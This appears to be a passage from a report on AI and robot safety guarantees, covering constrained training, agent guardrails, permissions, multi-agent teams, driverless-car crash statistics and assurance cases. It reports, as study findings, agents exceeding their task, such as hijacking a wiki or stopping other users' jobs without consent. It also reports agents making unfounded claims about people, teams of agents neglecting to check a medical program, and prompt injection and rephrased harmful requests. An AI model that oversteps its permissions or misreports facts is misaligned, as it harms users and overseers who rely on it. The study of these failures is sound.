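The test still allows safe answers to compensate for harmful ones. For the 100 answers above, the standard deviation is about 1.81. At 90% confidence, t is 1.29, so U is about −0.17 and the model passes. At 99% confidence, U is 0.03 and the model fails. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, it would pass at 99% too, even though a tenth of the answers would still be harmful, because more data makes the estimate of the average more certain.

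Chittepu and colleagues prove that their method returns a model over the limit with probability at most δ, which the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Users can break the second assumption by rephrasing a harmful request until it works. The meaning of the limit is also uncertain, because the training doesn't tie a cost of 0 to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Unlike Dai and colleagues, Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on rankings, and adding the same number to every cost doesn't change the rankings.

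In 30 trials with δ = 10%, the method never returned a model over the limit. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would have about a 4% chance of doing the same, so the result supports the claim. However, every candidate passed the final test, so the trials included no case of the test rejecting an unsafe one.

### A limit on every answer as the model writes it

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, constrain a language model's answers during generation without changing the model. They adapt Sauté RL so that the state consists of the prompt, the text so far and the remaining safety budget, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The harm scores subtracted from the budget cannot be negative, so a polite ending cannot offset a harmful beginning, and one user's harmless answer cannot offset another's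 harmful one.

Their system, InferenceGuard, writes several possible continuations, a few tokens at a time. A small network predicts whether each one will finish within the budget, and the search keeps the most promising ones.

As with Sauté RL, the proof that answers stay within the budget with probability one assumes an optimal policy and an infinite penalty, and InferenceGuard has neither. Its network also makes errors, and its search may find no safe continuation among the few it tries. With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the budget on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which Dai and colleagues had already trained for safety over three rounds. The tests did not include deliberate attempts to trick the model.

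The mathematical model covers only the generation of the answer. The user takes no actions in it, so the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state. The claim of probability one therefore covers the text but not what the user does after reading it.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. The paper also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs and not just the mean. That should make it harder for safe answers to offset harmful ones, since a distribution in which a tenth of the answers are harmful differs markedly from one with none.

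A constraint on every answer limits only the scores that the cost model assigns, so a harmful answer that the model scores as harmless satisfies even the strictest of these constraints. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on their combined data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe.

### A guardrail that recovers instead of refusing

Most guardrails for language models classify a proposed output and block it if it looks unsafe. Blocking helps when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is when a user asks for bomb-making instructions. But it is dangerous for an agent to stop steering a moving car.

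Pandya and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter for language-model agents. Like the filters for robots, it has a monitor and a fallback policy. One small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, serves as both and is trained by reinforcement learning to learn which actions can still lead to a safe outcome. Its reward depends on what happens in a simulator, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, not on how dangerous the text sounds.

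In the main test, an agent steers a simulated car that moves at constant speed past two round obstacles. It receives a written description of the scene and chooses left, right or straight ahead. The table shows how well several fallback policies drove the car on their own:

| | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
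| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

In the remaining runs, the car neither failed nor reached the goal. The guardrail's results were fairly close to those of the filter with access to the true state, so the written description contained most of the information the guardrail needed. The language models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may drive much better without special training.

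The monitor was less reliable than the fallback policy. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which the fallback policy could not recover. The safety-filter theorem requires every approval to be correct, so these errors rule out a guarantee, and Pandya and colleagues do not claim one.

They also tested a monitor that predicts whether the next action will cause a crash and stops the agent if so. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the car hit anything, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Combining this monitor with a good recovery policy barely helped, because by the time a crash was one step away, it was often too late to steer clear.

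In another test, set in a shop, refusing to act could also fail. The agent had a budget of $50 and could remove at most five items before the shop charged for whatever was left in the cart, so an agent that refused to change an over-budget cart would have overspent. The guardrail met the budget for seven of eight starting carts. Without special training, GPT-4o also met it for seven, and a Llama model with eight billion parameters met it for five. Eight carts are too few to distinguish the three clearly.

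In the last test, the guardrail advised a simulated driver played by another language model. This driver failed in 54.7% of runs without advice and in 25.4% when the guardrail stepped in with a sentence of advice. The guardrail had an important advantage because the filter with access to the true state supplied the correct action, and the guardrail only had to phrase it persuasively. A second simulated driver responded only to advice that seemed urgent, and its failures fell much less, from 67.8% to 57.1%.

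The guardrail responded to this driver by stressing the danger and writing its instructions in capitals, and it intervened in 72% of steps. A real driver might soon learn to ignore such frequent warnings, as the drivers in the IIHS study learned the timing of their reminders, but the test could not show this because its simulated driver's behavior was fixed.

### Spending limits, permissions and confirmation

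Some constraints do not need to predict what the model will do. Suppose a personal agent can shop and send email through its user's accounts, and the payment service applies this rule:

allow a payment p only if p + (total already spent this month) ≤ £300

The total can then never exceed £300, whatever the model writes, even if a malicious web page has tricked it. This is a robust guarantee, with the model in place of the unpredictable human. It would also have enforced the budget on every cart in the shopping test without any training. But the shop would have rejected the over-budget carts whole, so the user would have received nothing.

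The guarantee depends on three conditions that an assessor can check. Every payment must go through the rule. The service must record each payment before it checks the next, because otherwise two payments of £200 could both pass while the recorded total is still zero. The agent must also have no way to change the rule, since agents sometimes act far outside their task, as when a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a public wiki in 2026.

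Even a perfect spending limit doesn't prevent most of the mistakes an agent can make. The agent can still buy the wrong medicine for £8, sign a contract that costs nothing until next year, or fail to pay the rent. Limits on single purchases are weaker still, since twenty purchases of £40 add up to £800.

*Permissions* determine which actions an agent can take. An agent that can only read email cannot send any. One that can message only the user's contacts cannot write to strangers directly, but it could still send a contact a private medical letter. Permissions that may be harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent that can both read the user's files and post on a website can publish the files. An agent that writes code can get around a narrow permission if someone with wider permissions later runs the code.

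*Confirmation* asks the user to approve an action before it happens. It guarantees only that the user had a chance to object. As whenever a person supervises a machine, the user's attention fades if the agent asks too often. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a year, of which 100 are irreversible and two of those are serious mistakes. If the agent asks only about the 100 irreversible actions and the user catches 90% of mistakes, 0.2 serious mistakes a year get through. If it asks about all 5,000 and the user catches only 20%, 1.6 get through. Designers can make fewer actions irreversible, for instance by holding each email for ten minutes so the user can cancel it.

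The user also has to see what will really happen. The payment service should display the amount and recipient itself, because the agent's summary may be false. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested assistants that arranged group meals and trips. In more than half of the runs with a team of Claude agents, at least one agent made an unfounded claim about a person, according to another Claude model that judged the transcripts.

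### One agent for each user

Those assistants had a further difficulty because each served a different person. In every scenario, one user made a specific request, such as an early meal to fit a medication schedule. The final order or booking met the request about twice as often when a single agent served the whole group as when each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

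In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request in time to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the message in its context when it ordered in only 47–67% of runs. Written instructions against ordering too early helped, but the teams still did much worse than the single agent.

A rule outside the model worked better. Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs in which Claude teams had failed, but blocked the checkout until the ordering agent had read all its messages. The teams then respected the request in 73% of runs with Claude Opus 5 and 62% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% when the runs were repeated without the block. Many runs still failed because the rule guarantees only that the agent has received the message, not that it acts on it.

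The same pattern appeared in three other settings, although its causes differed:

- Researchers' agents shared a budget for computing. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, and a single agent achieved 64%. In larger teams, many agents never did anything.
- Programmers' agents competed to get corrections into a software release. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value, and a single agent more than 90%.
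- Patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a full clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70% of cases, and a single agent in 85%. Among the patients these teams failed, some agent usually held all the facts but did not act on them.

Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could not message each other, but could still read shared patient notes, had a higher success rate than teams that could message (81% versus 70%) across all the clinic runs that both kinds of team completed. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the messaging teams' success rate to 95%, above the single agent's.

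Permissions can conflict with the group's interests. In the computing test, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. A designer could easily forbid this by letting each agent control only its own user's jobs. But runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it. The designer has to decide whether the system must protect users' control over their own jobs or may trade it for a better total.

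### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also produce worse results together when they all work for the same person. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the test group had sepsis. At $1,000 per patient, the program can treat only 14 people, so it misses at least half of the cases. Catching 95% costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

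A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the single model, or from the same team's results on another task.

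Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

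This evidence is good but not conclusive. The adjustment shows only an association. The language model that classified the behaviours was given each run's result before the transcripts, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

Most of the obvious remedies did not work reliably. Group chats helped some models with the sepsis task but not others. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification hardly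 affected how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making each agent more cautious.

The combination also worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The study covers only Claude models, and it uses the single agent's choice as the standard, which may not be the right balance between lives and money.

A company that runs its own team of agents can appoint a safety lead. When the agents belong to different users, there may be nobody with the authority to do so. The operator of a shared service, such as a calendar or checkout, can still enforce rules, but only on actions that go through that service.

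## Checking whether a claimed guarantee holds

Suppliers usually state a guarantee in one sentence, such as "the arm is proven safe around people", and somebody else has to decide whether to rely on it. That person can work through seven questions in order:

1. Which failures does the claim rule out? A proof that the moving gripper never touches a hand does not cover a dropped casting.
2. Which criterion does it meet? A limit on the average allows single runs that are far worse. A rate also needs a unit. One failure in 10,000 handovers sounds rare, but a worker who takes 200 parts a shift gets through 10,000 handovers in ten working weeks.
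3. What does it assume about people? The answer should include a set of actions or their probabilities, and say whose behaviour the data describe.
4. What does it assume about the machine? Stopping time, load and sensor delay all belong here. Yang and colleagues point out that an error in an early stage, such as perception, changes the inputs of every later stage, so a proof about the planning software alone covers only part of the machine.
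5. Did somebody prove the claim or measure it, and for which version of the system?
6. Does it hold during training or only afterwards? If the arm keeps learning at the bench, the worker is there while it learns.
7. What does the machine do when an assumption fails?

### Four kinds of support

The fifth question has more than two possible answers:

| Support | Example at the bench | What it cannot show |
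|---|---|---|
| Proof about a model | No hand movement up to 2 metres per second leads to contact | That real hands stay below that speed, or that the real arm brakes like the model |
| Probability computed from a model | The chance of contact is 0.1% per shift, if workers reach early one time in ten | That workers reach early one time in ten |
| Statistical bound from data | With 95% confidence, there is at most one contact per million hours | That the bound still holds with other workers or new software |
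| Observed success rate | 100 handovers out of 100 went well | How much worse the true rate could be |

Many claims mix these kinds. Suppose a proof assumes a stopping time of at most 0.3 seconds, and the evidence for this is 50 test stops, none of which took longer. With 95% confidence, the tests show only that no more than about 6% of stops take longer. Even if the proof has no errors, its conclusion depends on this fairly weak evidence.

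A method can also have a proof that does not apply to the version people tested. For the method of Vignola and colleagues, which tests a learning robot's policy in M sampled models, the proof needs at least one sample to be close to the truth. To ensure this with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to take

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e⁻ᵏ)

The number k grows with the number of state variables, the possible error in the starting model and the accuracy required. With δ = 5%, k = 10 requires about 66,000 samples and k = 20 requires about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues observed that far fewer were enough in practice, but they measured this rather than proved it.

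### How many failure-free hours are enough

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it meets a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours therefore takes three million failure-free hours. A single arm working 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years to collect them, and a fleet of 1,000 arms would need 18 months. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

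Good machines can also fail this test. An arm that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of running for three million hours without a failure. An arm that fails a tenth as often still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in that time. Engineers therefore usually calculate the performance level of a protective device from the failure rates of its parts instead of waiting for it to fail.

The formula also assumes that nothing relevant changes. Hours from a quiet night shift are weak evidence about a busy day shift, and the count of hours may have to start again from zero after a software update that alters how the arm moves.

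### Kalra and Paddock's calculation for road deaths

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They worked per mile. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles give a confidence of C = 1 − Rⁿ, so

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

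A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs many more miles. If its true rate is λ and the human rate is H, the distance needed to show that it is safer is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The two numbers in the bracket correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table gives the results for a fleet that is 20% better than human drivers, along with the other distances:

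| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| That it is safer, if its true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish a low death rate before cars go on sale. They recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes alongside it, and rules that regulators can revise as evidence comes in. Their largest figures, though, are for a fleet that lowers the death rate slightly. For a fleet that halves it, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles.

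### What the crash record now supports

Waymo has since driven far enough to test part of this, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At the 2013 American fatality rate, human driving over that distance would result in about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would barely establish a lower rate. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately, so it combines them with serious injuries.

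Less severe crashes are frequent enough to compare. Researchers from IIHS carried out an independent analysis of Waymo's crashes, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, describe. They had federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, a period in which Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The table gives crashes per million miles:

| Source and type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
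|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Waymo: any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues: serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues: injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

In both analyses, the cars crash much less often than the average human driver nearby. Both leave out motorways, and neither covers snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities.

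The larger record also helps show whether a good total hides a shift of risk onto people outside the car. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists. The rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, but with so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Over its longer distance, Waymo counts nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with about 65 expected for human drivers, and seven that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93.

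### Disputes about the human baseline

Most of the disagreement is about the human crash rate. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure for the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The reporting correction raises the rate by only about 47%, so it explains little of the fivefold gap. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, including Oakland, and don't correct for unreported crashes. Even against their lower baseline, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, so the existence of a reduction is much more certain than its size.

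Another problem is deciding what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas people often don't report minor damage such as a dented bumper. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. This screening makes the comparison fairer, but other readers might classify some incidents differently.

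Driverless cars also travel empty between rides, when they have no passenger to injure. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human ones, nobody was in the car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates how much empty cars affect injury rates across all companies that report to the government. Among fairly severe crashes, 66% of those with human drivers injured somebody, compared with 28% for driverless cars. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain the whole improvement. But a passenger who wants to know the risk of a ride would still need figures for occupied cars, and nobody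 publishes the mileage for those.

The average human baseline includes old cars as well as careless drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that accounts for the age of the cars. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models. Drivers' attention is harder to account for. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, argues for comparison with a "careful and competent" driver. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver when assessing collision avoidance, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

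The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the view that comparisons between Waymos and human drivers would be more credible if they did not come from Waymo. The work by Teoh and colleagues partly addresses this concern, although it still relies on the mileage that Waymo publishes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

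Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The comparison cannot show how often a company's cars crash. Jang also found that selecting crashes in the federal data that are coded as having no driver returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other, because Cruise coded its driverless cars as remotely operated. Counting every crash with a towed car as severe makes reversing crashes look ten times more common among driverless cars. The excess disappears if only the other vehicle's tow counts, because operators often tow their own cars after minor contact.

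### Assurance cases

Crash rates come too late to decide whether to release a car. Waymo says it makes that decision with a safety case, then uses the crash record to check whether the process worked. A safety case is an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) distinguishes arguments about the product ("the system is free of this hazard"), about the process ("the developers followed this standard") and about how much confidence the other arguments deserve. An assessor should not accept an argument about the process in place of one about the product, since a team can follow every step of a standard and still overlook a hazard.

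Gleirscher and Kugele write that engineers have to show both that a product's specification allows no relevant hazard and that its design meets the specification. Even if no part fails, a robot can kill somebody if nobody specified that it must stop early enough for a moving person.

The welding cell that Gleirscher and Calinescu studied shows where a verified controller fits in. One of its hazards is an operator standing close to the welding spot while the robot and welder are running. The controller must then switch off the welder and bring the robot to a monitored stop. Work may resume only after the operator has left and somebody has carried out a reset. An assurance case for "the welder does not injure the operator" could look like this:

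| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The analysis covers every way the operator can come too close | Expert review of the hazard list |
| The sensors detect an operator who does | Detection trials |
| After detection, the controller always makes the cell safe before an accident | Proof by model checking |
| The installed software behaves like the model | Code review and tests |
| The welder switches off within the assumed time | Timing measurements |

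The verified controller supplies the third row. If each of the other four claims has a 1% chance of being false, the whole argument could have up to a 4% chance of failing, no matter how rigorous the proof is.

The layout makes missing evidence easier to find, but the people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so a reviewer should also look for evidence against each row. It is also unclear whether standard forms of argument improve safety claims. Gleirscher and Kugele surveyed two decades of work and found a lack of research on this question.

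### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that developers of powerful AI systems support their safety claims mathematically. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, combines a *world model*, a *specification* and a *verifier* that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. At the bench, the world model could be the equations for the arm and a limit on how fast hands move, the specification could be the 10-centimetre rule, and the verifier could be a program that computes every position the arm and hand could reach.

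A verifier can check a proposed plan without knowing how the AI found it, just as a safety filter can check commands from any task policy. The approach could therefore work for neural networks that nobody fully understands.

One objection is that people and open environments are too complicated to model. We have no equations for predicting what a crowd or a chatbot's user will do next. Specifications have the same problem, because a rule such as "injure nobody" is only as good as the model of how injuries happen. A proof based on a poor model might do harm if people rely on it and drop other precautions.

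The reply is that the world model, like the action bounds for the robot arm, can allow a wide range of human actions without predicting which ones people will take or assigning them probabilities. If the machine observes something the model rules out, it can switch to a fallback policy.

This reply is convincing for the robot arm, because a few physical limits cover most of the ways it can hurt someone. It is much weaker for a chatbot. Almost any answer could lead to harm if the model allows every possible use of it, so the verifier would reject nearly everything. A narrower model would need assumptions about people, and the objection is that those assumptions are unreliable.

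Researchers have since built systems with some or all of these parts. The shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues presented in 2025 has all three, but it assumes the transition probabilities are known. Vignola and colleagues' robot instead learns its world model from data, and their method has also run on real hardware. Neither system includes a person who adapts to the machine. The guardrail by Pandya and colleagues is closer to the AI systems the proposal is meant for, but its monitor makes too many errors to support a guarantee. The full combination therefore works where the world is small or well understood, but modelling people remains an open problem.

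### Watching the assumptions during use

A guarantee that was sound at approval can stop holding without anyone noticing, so the operator has to keep checking its assumptions. The camera that protects the worker at the bench can also record how fast hands move. Suppose the safety case assumes that a hand exceeds 2 metres per second in at most one handover in 10,000. If the camera records five such movements in the first 10,000 handovers, the assumption is probably wrong, because a true rate of one in 10,000 would produce five or more only about 0.4% of the time.

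Such a log can be used to detect a problem only after people have broken the assumption several times, so the machine also needs an immediate response, such as slowing down whenever a hand moves too fast. Some departures from the assumptions require other instruments to detect. For example, a camera that tracks hands cannot detect that a worker has stopped watching the gripper. Margins from conformal calibration also need checking, because workers who react to the arm can make the recorded errors unrepresentative.

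Near misses provide evidence sooner than injuries because they are more common. If one near miss in 100 ends in contact, a limit of one contact per million hours corresponds to one near miss per 10,000 hours. The operator could then support the limit with 30,000 hours free of near misses instead of three million hours free of contact. This reduction depends on the ratio of 100 to 1. A new gripper with a sharper edge or a longer reach could change that ratio, as could a filter that prevents mild near misses but not severe ones.

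The log should also record each intervention by the safety filter. If the filter corrected the arm 20 times a shift in spring and 60 times in autumn, something has changed, even if nobody has been hurt. A fall in the number could mean that people are behaving more predictably, or that a dirty lens has stopped the filter from detecting them.

The recording rules have to stay the same, or the operator has to adjust for any change. The US government raised its reporting threshold for driverless cars in June 2025, so the number of reported crashes per mile would fall even if the cars drove as before. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

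The operator should decide in advance which changes would require withdrawing the claim. New software, a different gripper, a faster production target and a group of new workers are all reasonable triggers. The arm can keep running at a lower speed, under a guarantee that doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption, until somebody has repeated the relevant tests. Software updates also complicate crash statistics. Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few for each version. The pooled record shows how the service has performed overall, but a dangerous fault in the newest version could take a long time to show up in it.

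### Auditing a claim about the bench robot

Suppose a supplier writes: "Our arm is proven 99.99% safe. In 100,000 trial handovers, it injured nobody." The supplier also provides the technical file, and an assessor goes through the seven questions.

The trial counted injuries that needed first aid, and the proof concerns a gripper that moves within 10 centimetres of a hand. Neither covers a dropped casting, so the assessor asks for separate evidence about the grip.

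The 99.99% figure is per handover. A worker with 200 handovers a shift and 220 shifts a year takes part in 44,000 handovers a year, so this figure would allow 4.4 injuries per worker every year. The trial supports a lower injury rate, below 3 in 100,000 handovers by the 3/n rule, but that still allows 1.3 injuries per worker every year. To support a limit of one injury in 100 years of work, the supplier would need about 13 million handovers without an injury.

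Twelve trained volunteers carried out all the handovers. If the arm is dangerous mainly for certain people, such as those who reach unusually early, the relevant sample is the 12 volunteers, not the 100,000 handovers. Even if the volunteers were a random sample of the workforce, up to 22% of workers could be of a kind the trial missed.

The proof assumes that the machine's arm stops within 0.3 seconds. The supplier measured this with an empty gripper, but the file gives 0.4 seconds when the gripper holds a casting. In the extra tenth of a second, a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres, which is twice the protected gap.

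A claimed guarantee may be proved for one part of a system and only measured for another. Here, the proof covers the braking calculation, but the network that finds the hand has only been tested, with no misses in 20,000 images. This supports a rate below 1.5 misses per 10,000 images. At ten images a second, there could still be about five misses an hour.

After installation, the arm keeps adjusting its movements to suit the worker. The filter's proof holds for any task policy, so this learning does not invalidate it. The trial record does not apply to the arm once it is learning, because the supplier switched learning off during the trial.

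An assumption behind the guarantee fails when the camera loses sight of a hand, because the filter keeps using the last known position for one second, in which the hand could travel 2 metres. The assessor asks the supplier to make the arm brake immediately instead.

The assessor rejects the 99.99% figure. The assessor can accept a narrower claim once the supplier has recalculated the distances for a stopping time of 0.4 seconds and changed how the system responds when it loses track of a hand. The narrower claim is that the gripper will not move within 10 centimetres of a hand, provided that the camera detects the hand, its reading is at most 50 milliseconds old, the hand moves no faster than 2 metres per second and the loaded arm stops within 0.4 seconds. The factory then has to log all four conditions from the first shift.
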